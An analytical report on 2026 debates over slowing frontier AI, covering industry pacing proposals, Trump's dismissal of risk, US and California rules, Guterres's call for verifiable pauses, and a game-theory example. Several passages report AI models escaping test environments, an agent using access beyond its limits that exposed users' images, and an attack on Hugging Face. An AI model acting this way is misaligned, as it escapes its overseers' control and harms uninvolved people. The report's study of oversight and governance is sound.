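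The companies' answer is less convincing about what each could do alone. OpenAI had already paused some of its training unilaterally in August, so a short delay was clearly feasible. The argument from competition is stronger against long delays, which could let a rival take the lead for good. But Anthropic helps drive that competition, and Amodei admitted in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example on safety, and so pushes others to race as well.

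### Do the leading companies gain from regulation?

Other critics suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules protect the firms they are meant to restrain. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the July statement had drawn the same complaint. Other complaints were that the statement was naive about China and that the industry could simply stop, a point Sacks later made.

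The suspicion has an ordinary commercial logic. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a shared limit on the pace of development tends to preserve companies' relative positions. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

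Karpf also criticised the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power behind them. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's voluntary version but a weaker one to Amodei's full proposal, because he also wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory.

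Some of Amodei's requests fit the theory of regulatory capture poorly. In November he wrote that US states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than any federal one, and that complying with regulation should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. A company looking for comfortable rules would normally want the opposite. Commercial advantage is also a poor explanation for Coxon, who had just quit his job. Even if every executive had a selfish motive, that would be a reason to check their proposals carefully, but not evidence of whether the danger is real.

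### Who had slowed down by December 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their own work by December, but each did so alone and for a limited time.

On 18 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which was either a second pause or a continuation of the first. According to 凤凰网, the September pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, exposing users' images. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

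On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. He also said he would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January.

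Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement by delaying a new model's work on its successor. Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times interpreted the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

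In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days. He compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. Amodei rejects stopping as both infeasible and undesirable.

These delays were also small compared with the acceleration that had worried Amodei. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double the old speed, a company that stops for six weeks returns to its old trend six weeks after it resumes.

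A coordinated slowdown was harder to arrange. That autumn Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them. On 30 November Altman and Brockman were still asking for shared safety standards, so that a more cautious company would not fall behind its rivals.

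## Trump's dismissal of the risk and the US rules in force, 13 to 15 September

President Trump answered the call for a slowdown within a day. On 13 and 14 September he argued that the feared disasters would not happen, that limits on AI would help China, that the United States already had the guardrails it needed, and that the people raising the alarm had hidden motives. Much of this is hard to test, but the claim about guardrails can be checked against the laws and orders in force that week. They covered hacking and fraud at length but barely addressed AI systems that their makers cannot control.

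### From Doonbeg to Truth Social

Trump spent that weekend in Ireland, where his golf resort in Doonbeg was hosting the Irish Open. On Sunday 13 September a reporter there asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. According to Superville and Tang, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that he said were "bringing up things that won't happen". But he also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", which seems to mean rules of some kind.

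AI came up again when Trump talked to reporters on the flight home, according to RTL Today. *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, a National Public Radio story (Duster, 2026), described him that day as opposed to a slowdown but not to "some guardrails".

On Monday 14 September, Trump posted about AI six times on Truth Social. He first wrote that the only control or guardrails AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and told AI's critics to "BEWARE!", according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He also wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. In a separate post, he attributed the concerns to America's lead over every other country and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Both remarks appear in Associated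 Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

In one post, Trump applied the word "hoax" to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In another post, he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster", and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities".

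That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported.

On Sunday Trump allowed for some rules, but on Monday he wrote that the right president was the only control AI needed.

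### "Things that won't happen"

Trump likened the fear of AI to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, his two impeachments and warnings about climate change, all of which he calls hoaxes. He gave no technical reason for believing that AI would stay under control.

The Russia investigation and the impeachments were disputes about Trump's own conduct. Even if he is right about them all, they have no bearing on what an AI system can do. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists also warned of a danger that governments found expensive to prevent. But the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming, so the comparison weakens his case.

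Trump also chose to deny a version of the warning that was easier to dismiss than Amodei's. Amodei had written about software agents hijacking computers across the internet, and he based that forecast on a July attack involving Hugging Face. To show that this warning was a hoax, Trump would have had to dispute what happened in that attack or explain why more capable models would not do something worse, and his posts did neither.

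"Won't happen" is also a strong claim. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, say a one in fifty chance, might still want the government to prepare, as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Trump's conclusion holds only if the chance is close to zero or preparing has very large drawbacks.

Huang was the most prominent person in the industry on Trump's side. According to ABC News, he has called the risks of AI overblown, and he and Trump agreed on the phone that there was too much alarmism. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI models, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. That doesn't make Huang wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his commercial interests has the same reason to discount Huang's reassurance.

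### China and the golden goose

Trump's argument about China assumes that limits would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones, that China is close enough to overtake the United States, and that whoever wins the AI race will keep the advantage. It also assumes that winning makes AI safer, and Superville and Tang report that Trump said it would help address the risks.

He and Amodei disagree mainly about the last assumption. If AI is dangerous mainly because hostile governments might misuse it, it makes sense for the US to want to have the most capable systems. But if the danger is loss of control, a country that wins the race by cutting safety work may just be the first to lose control. "Whoever wins AI wins" is therefore a good argument only if AI will obey the winner, which the people giving the warnings doubt.

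Trump supported the China argument with two factual claims. He said the United States was leading "by a lot", which, if true, would leave it more room to slow down without falling behind. The size of the lead also mattered a good deal in the talks with Beijing. He also wrote that Xi Jinping had recently promised not to obstruct AI in China. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Trump didn't say where Xi had made the promise.

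Four months earlier, on 15 May, Trump told reporters on his way home from talks in China that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026), a repost of a story in The Hill. Such an agreement would bind both countries, so his objection that limits only help China would not apply to it. Xi was due at the White House later in September.

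In his "Golden Goose" post, Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He had some evidence for their economic importance, and a slowdown would have had economic costs. Associated Press reported that the AI build-out has accounted for a large share of US economic growth in his second term, and that stocks slipped on Monday morning as investors considered the prospect of a slower build-out.

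Trump's own example was weaker. He wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced the week before that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data centre sites, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from Google about permits. Building permits are also separate from rules on how companies test their models, so a government could make data centres easier to build and still require safety tests for the AI that runs in them.

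### The president as guardrail

Trump claims that a strong and smart president is enough. This is true only if the president learns of a danger in time, wants to act and has the legal power to do so. Every later president would also have to be equally capable, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

As his one example, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Associated Press mentions two clashes he may have had in mind. In one, the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

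In the other case, the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. This is better support for Trump, because it shows that a president can sometimes stop a particular model. But a temporary ban on one company's model does not set rules for what other companies may build, and officials have to find out about a model before they can ban it.

Trump had also accepted the need for rules several times that year but never said which ones. When a reporter asked him in May what sort of guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he answered, the "guardrails that we talk about all the time". On 2 July he said, "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Goddard, 2026, *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible*). These statements and his remarks in Doonbeg suggest that he could accept light regulation and objected mainly to a slowdown. His aides could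 have turned that position into a policy, but "as little as possible" does not define the minimum, and people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about what the minimum should be.

### Hidden motives

Trump called his opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today. He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He gave no evidence that any of these people were working together.

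Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had told the companies that they could slow down by themselves, blames the alarm on what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded group that includes people who served under Biden. Basu reported that in the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, and linked it to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Companies that sell access to closed models do at least have a motive, since they would gain if regulators restricted free ones.

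But Trump's question about bankruptcy conflicts with this. If regulation would ruin the AI companies, their leaders have no selfish reason to ask for it, and the simplest explanation is that they are worried. They would have a selfish reason if it shielded them from cheaper rivals, but then it wouldn't bankrupt them. Trump's posts described both a conspiracy and a plan by the companies to ruin themselves, and he did not explain how the two fit together.

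He also overstated what Altman was asking for. Altman wrote that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but the government help he said the companies would need was for "international coordination". An unnamed person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that Trump had met Altman the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas.

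### The rules in force on 14 September 2026

Trump also counted existing law, under which the government can regulate and prosecute AI companies, as a guardrail. The table lists the main federal measures and the most relevant state laws, and what each required of AI companies that day.

| Measure | What it asked of AI companies | Did it reach frontier AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order (January 2025) | Nothing | No; it ended a reporting duty that did |
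| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Nothing | Only through government research and testing |
| Order on state AI laws (December 2025) | Nothing | No; it threatened state laws that might |
| Federal testing agreements (latest in May 2026) | Signatories let officials test models before release | Yes, if a company signed |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Nothing compulsory; companies could offer models for review | Yes, for hacking ability |
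| Federal criminal law | Not to break into computers or commit fraud | Mostly misuse, after the event |
| Federal consumer law | Not to deceive customers or treat them unfairly | Indirectly, through false safety claims |
| California's frontier AI law (in effect since January 2026) | To publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes, including loss of control |
| New York's frontier AI law (takes effect in January 2027) | Nothing yet | Not yet |

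The federal government had once required more. President Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies building models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order gave officials early notice of these models but no power to block them. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

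Meanwhile, the administration concentrated on growth. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the administration's July 2025 plan as a "policy roadmap" for winning the AI race. Trump signed three orders alongside the plan, covering ideological bias in AI the government buys, permits for data centres and exports of American AI, but none of the orders limits what a frontier model may do.

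The plan was less dismissive of the risk than Trump's later posts. Fourteen months before he called the danger a hoax, his administration recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and pay for research into how people can understand and control AI systems.

### The June 2026 order and its limits

Trump's strongest evidence that federal guardrails existed was an order he had signed three months earlier, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm briefing Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier AI before release. It works in stages:

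1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
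4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that banks, hospitals and utilities, for instance, can strengthen their defences before attackers have anything similar.

This is a sensible way to reduce one kind of misuse, but each step depends on the company's consent. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can decline to take part, or take part and release its model regardless of what the testers find.

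The administration had considered a slightly stronger draft that gave the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary. Trump postponed the signing ceremony, which was planned for 21 May. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had told him voluntary vetting might become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

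The tests also cover only part of the danger. They measure a model's skill at hacking, which matters for the internet-wide attack Amodei described, but not whether the model follows its makers' instructions or could help someone build a biological weapon. The review takes place shortly before release, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Even if the framework had been in place in July and OpenAI had taken part, the review might have come too late to prevent that attack.

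Outsiders could not judge how well the framework worked either. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details. The details were still secret on 10 September, three days before Trump's remarks in Doonbeg, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

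Some secrecy is arguably justified, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass it. But the administration withheld much more than the tests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, complained that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are.

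A second, older federal programme, run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The government could still test many of the leading models, but the public would learn less about the results.

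### Prosecuting people who use AI

Trump's claim that the government could prosecute was better supported. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, and it names the federal laws against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. It also mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Directing an AI agent to break into a hospital's network is much the same crime as doing it by hand.

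These laws are poorly suited to cases where developers lose control of an AI. The main federal hacking law generally requires that a person accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems against its developer's wishes, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent. The victims could sue for negligence, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

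Consumer law has a similar gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so an AI company that lies about its safety testing risks legal action. But a company does not deceive anyone by saying openly that it has not solved alignment, as several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had done.

### State laws that Trump wanted to override

The only binding US rules in force that dealt specifically with catastrophic risk from frontier AI were in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act applies to companies that train the largest models, and the biggest of these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and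 the causes listed in the law include a model evading its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Even California's law sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably qualify only under the rule on deception. The law also leaves each company to write its own safety plan and does not let the state block a release.

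Other state laws mostly address more immediate harms. Texas bans AI built to encourage self-harm or crime, among other things. Colorado's legislators passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, then postponed it. Neither law would do much about a model that escapes its test environment.

Trump had spent much of the previous year trying to weaken state AI regulation. He argued that it undermined growth and called for a single federal standard to replace it, Fox News reported. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and that threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information, which could threaten disclosure laws like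 California's. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California's remained law.

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida warned that overriding the states would be a "subsidy to Big Tech". Lawmakers from both parties were regulating AI anyway by June, according to Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).

In September 2026 the US had no federal standard for frontier AI to replace state laws. There is a reasonable argument for a single standard, because a company that faces fifty different sets of rules will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. Trump's claim that guardrails already existed was true of crimes that people commit with AI, but for loss of control the country had voluntary federal tests and a California disclosure law of a kind that Trump wanted to override.

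### Congress, the White House and the voters

Congress would almost certainly have had to pass any compulsory federal rule. In May, Shivaram (2026) reported for National Public Radio that there was no sign of it doing so soon. The events of September led the leaders of both parties to speak more urgently, but they gave no more detail than before.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on television on 13 September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", Superville and Tang reported. He named no specific rules or technical safeguards. Like Trump, he wanted to keep the US lead over China. He proposed "one big meeting" with the industry's leaders, said he had discussed the issue with Trump, and called it a top priority for Congress. He also said that "we don't need everybody to panic right now".

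Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development, and cited the chief executives' statements. He criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the last part of September. But he didn't propose a bill that day either. He said only that AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met on Tuesday.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNN on Sunday that he expected officials responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology to meet that week to discuss next steps. He thought Trump would also want to hear from members of Congress who were worried about the pace of AI. Trump was still talking about some kind of guardrails that day, but on Monday he called the danger a hoax. By Tuesday Vice President JD Vance and Johnson had backed him, while Democrats called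 on Congress to act, according to Stan.

Johnson could support both Trump and some form of safety rules because neither man had said what the rules would be. Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had failed over the years, although lawmakers agreed that more guardrails were needed.

With midterm elections coming in November, both parties had a reason to keep talking about AI. Former President Barack Obama had advised Democrats the previous week to campaign on it, with plans for safety, children and jobs. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road with its headlights off, and said of Trump, "looks like he nodded off again".

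Much of the public's discontent was about jobs, children's education and new data centres, which voters criticised particularly for taking farmland, using water and raising electricity bills. A voter can hold these views without thinking that AI will escape human control, so opposition to data centres is poor evidence of how many Americans shared Amodei's fears. The opposition still made AI awkward to defend before an election, even among Trump's supporters, many of whom favoured regulation, according to Fortune. Trump continued to support data centres, while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from them.

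## Guterres's warning of 16 September

Two days after Trump's posts, Guterres met reporters in New York to preview the General Assembly's high-level week. According to *UN chief warns of global uncertainty as world leaders prepare* (Abel, 2026), he discussed UN reform and then the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine before turning to AI. AI took up nearly half of his remarks, according to Global Issues. His main claim about AI was that pauses would not work if companies or countries made them separately and nobody could check them.

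### From AI's benefits to its dangers

Guterres began by saying that AI could speed up sustainable development, improve learning, strengthen health systems and help countries withstand climate change. A slowdown would also delay these gains, so its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the wait.

Guterres then said that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". Some wanted a pause, and many more wanted guardrails. AsiaOne took him to be referring to Dario Amodei's proposal, although Amodei had asked companies to slow down, not to stop.

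"We cannot afford to ignore concerns that have been raised," Guterres said, "especially by those on the frontlines". AI developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have money at stake and disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg, like Amodei, is on the frontlines, but he kept Meta out of the call for a slowdown. Guterres's wording allows for this disagreement, because a government can take a warning seriously, investigate it and decide that it is exaggerated. Guterres could also draw on the UN's Scientific Panel, which had less to gain and had already warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC.

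He then argued that "national action is essential" because the first responsibility of any government is to protect its citizens, including from AI. Even a government that distrusts the UN could agree with this. But he also called global coordination indispensable, because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. For example, a country could regulate its own AI companies strictly and still have its hospitals attacked by a model that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

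Guterres said that good intentions would not be enough if people wanted AI development to slow down once its risks grew too great. He also wanted countries to agree on how to identify "when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards, or additional measures". Both statements suggest that development could continue until the risk passes some limit, and he did not say that it should slow down now. He was more cautious about calling for a slowdown than Amodei, who thought the reasons for one already existed.

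Guterres did not say where the limit should be. He pointed to the Scientific Panel as a source of evidence, but the General Assembly has barred the Panel from recommending policy. The Panel could tell governments that a risk is growing, but the governments would have to decide when it had become too great.

Guterres wanted guardrails that make AI "safe, transparent, accountable, with human dignity at the centre". The description covers what guardrails should achieve but doesn't specify whether they would be laws, technical safeguards or company rules. Since he wanted countries to agree on them, he probably meant shared standards that each government would apply to its own companies.

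Guterres gave three existential threats (runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality) as a reason for countries to cooperate. At an earlier World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, he had named only climate change and an unlimited expansion of AI, and had said only that they could be existential, Virgin Radio Dubai reported. In an Associated Press interview the day after the press conference, he explained that inequality belonged on the list because it was becoming a serious driver of instability and conflict (Lederer, 2026, *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks*).

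### His answers on contact and a summit

When reporters asked what should happen next, Guterres conceded that geopolitical divisions might get in the way. As a modest first step, he suggested that the countries with the most advanced AI open a channel to one another, share what they know and agree on a few guardrails that all of them would apply. He named no countries, but any such list would start with the United States and China. Slodkowski reports that the two governments were already planning lower-level talks on AI risk for mid-September.

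In the interview the next day, he added mechanisms for transparency to this list. He also said the leading countries should help set up what would "ideally" be a multilateral mechanism that could guarantee the world avoids the risks. No mechanism can guarantee that, and the word "ideally" suggests he knew that such a mechanism was far off.

Guterres had ruled out an AI summit during the high-level week, but he thought it made "full sense at the right moment to have a serious international summit". He said it was "absolutely essential to have everybody on board", meaning governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

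Two or three governments can agree fairly quickly, while a summit of 193 governments, plus companies and campaigners, would probably be slow and produce a vaguer text. The two answers fit together best as stages, with the leading AI countries settling the basic limits and a summit then bringing in the rest. But governments absent from the first stage might resent having to accept its terms, especially as most of them had no part in the earlier AI initiatives outside the UN.

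### Was Guterres answering Trump?

Like Slodkowski, AsiaOne mentioned Trump; it listed his posts among the obstacles to a coordinated effort. Xinhua, Global Issues and Abel did not mention him. None of the five reports quotes Guterres naming Trump, so the direct contrast between the two men came from journalists.

The contrast with Trump was still fair. Guterres told governments not to ignore AI developers' concerns two days after Trump had called those concerns a hoax, and he almost certainly knew it would sound like a reply. But he had said nearly the same thing about developers' warnings in June 2023, so he didn't need Trump's remark as a reason to say it.

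He also had reasons to avoid a personal quarrel. He was due to meet Trump the following Tuesday, and the United States owed the UN billions of dollars. Lederer reports that Guterres planned to raise peace in Ukraine and the Middle East at that meeting, hoping these aims might unite American and UN efforts. He did not list AI as a topic, even though he had just called it an existential threat.

### What had changed since July

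Much of the message was familiar. In Geneva in July, Guterres had called for globally harmonised rules and said that "innovation needs guardrails", according to the Miami Herald. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that he also wanted a global governance system for AI. ("Vibe-coding" is slang for letting an AI write software from loose instructions.)

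In July Guterres had said that AI companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone could keep up, "including the people building it", and that societies were the subjects of an experiment "without a plan and without consent". In September, however, he presented some of the same people as witnesses whom governments should hear.

Guterres also described the danger more firmly than he had in Shanghai, where he said that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and "could also become one of its greatest risks". In September he told reporters that the world already faced an existential threat from runaway AI.

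On 16 September Guterres accepted that a slowdown in AI development might become necessary and said what it would take for one to work. This was his main addition to his July speeches, which had not discussed slowing down. He moved closer to the company leaders' position but also found a weakness in it, since some of them were offering voluntary restraint.

### Why separate pauses would fail

Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

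Global Issues describes an isolated pause as one that only a few countries join. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the most advanced work continues in China, and the American companies come under pressure to resume.

If a pause cannot be verified, a company might announce that it has halted training but continue in a data centre closed to outsiders. Even if every company is honest, each may suspect the others, and that suspicion can be enough to end the pause.

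An unevenly applied pause holds some participants back more than others. Suppose two governments promise the same limit on training, but one inspects companies for compliance while the other only sends them a letter. Companies in the stricter country will lose ground and soon complain about it.

Guterres was right that isolated pauses can't end a race between countries. OpenAI paused alone in September and, by its own account, lost ground to competitors. But a company that pauses to repair a model that keeps escaping may prevent that model's next attack, even if its rivals carry on.

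### A worked example with two countries

A simple game shows why verification matters. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

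If A expects B to slow down, it can get 3 by slowing down too or 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, it can get 0 by slowing down or 2 by racing, so it still races. Racing is A's better choice whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without either government being malicious or stupid.

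In an isolated pause, one country slows down while the other races, and the one that slows down gets 0. A promise that nobody can check doesn't help, because each country would still do better by breaking it.

Now suppose the countries agree to slow down and can check on each other. If one cheats, the other finds out with probability p and resumes racing at once, so both get 2. If the cheating goes unnoticed, the cheater gets 4. A cheater therefore gets 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p on average. Keeping the agreement gives each country 3, so slowing down is better once p is greater than one half, and the checks don't have to be perfect. For example, a cheater gets an average of 3.5 with a 25% chance of detection, but only 2.5 with a 75% chance.

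Checks have to improve as the prize grows. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 8p, and the chance of detection, p, would have to exceed seven eighths to deter it. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" sees a very large prize, so it should expect its rivals to be tempted to cheat and should insist on very good checks.

The speed of detection also matters. The calculation assumes that a cheating country gains nothing before it is caught. If it instead keeps a head start, getting 3 after detection while the other country gets 1, cheating yields 4 − p on average, which is more than 3 unless detection is certain. Late detection could be a serious problem with AI that helps build its own successors, because a lead of a few months might keep growing.

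Checks can't start an agreement by themselves, either. If A expects B to cheat, slowing down earns A 2 if it catches B and 0 if it doesn't, or 2p on average, where p is the chance of catching B. Racing earns A 2 for certain. So two countries that expect each other to cheat will both race, even with good checks.

Better checks reduce how much trust each side needs. When the chance of detection is 75%, slowing down is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply. At 90%, A only needs to think there is a little more than a one in five chance that B will comply. This is an argument for the contact between governments that Guterres wanted, because talking is one of the few ways to find out whether a rival is willing to slow down.

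### Where Trump and Guterres part

So far the example has left out the danger of AI itself. Suppose a country racing alone might lose control of its own systems, and this risk lowers its payoff by an average of L, to 4 − L. If L is greater than 1, racing alone is worth less than the 3 it would get if both countries slowed down. Slowing down is then the best reply to a rival that slows down, even without any checks. This can be true even if the chance of disaster is low. A 2% chance of a loss of 60 gives an L of 1.2, so racing alone would be worth 2.8.

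Trump and Guterres both think that a country that slows down while its rival races loses, but they differ over L. Trump called the danger a hoax, which puts L at about zero and makes racing the better choice in every case. Guterres spoke of a "gigantic disaster at global level", which implies a much larger L, although he offered no estimate. In this example, a warning can at most persuade governments that L is large, which would change what is in their own interest without Guterres needing any power to command them.

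But persuading one government isn't enough. If B fears AI and A doesn't, A will race, and B may race too to avoid falling behind. Even two frightened governments can race if each expects the other to, provided the added danger lowers each one's payoff by less than the 2 points it would lose by slowing down alone. A disaster may also cross borders, so A could slow down and still suffer from B's mistakes. Someone who takes the danger very seriously therefore still has good reason to want common limits and checks.

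The example is much simpler than the real situation, which has more than two players, including several companies in each of the leading countries. If an agreement needs five rivals to comply and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five comply is about 59%.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, either. L might be 0.9 or 1.1, and that small difference reverses the best reply to a rival that slows down. No test of current models is precise enough to distinguish the two values, so governments will tend to rely on what they already believe about AI.

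The countries are also unequal. A joint slowdown may be less attractive to the country behind because it could freeze the leader's advantage. If a slowdown is worth 2.2 to that country instead of 3, the chance of catching a cheat has to exceed 90%, not 50%. The leading country might lose little from a slowdown for the same reason.

Real governments also choose repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier because a country that cheats this year may lose its rival's cooperation for many years. But that threat is weak if one side thinks it could soon win permanently.

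### Objections to the warning

The most obvious complaint is that the UN couldn't enforce a slowdown. As Lederer puts it, a Secretary-General has no army, no intelligence service and not much money. Guterres himself gave critics further support when he said that the Security Council's paralysis had created an environment of impunity. He said many countries now ask, "If superpowers can violate the law, why can't we?" If powerful states ignore the rules against invading their neighbours, they may well ignore a rule about training AI.

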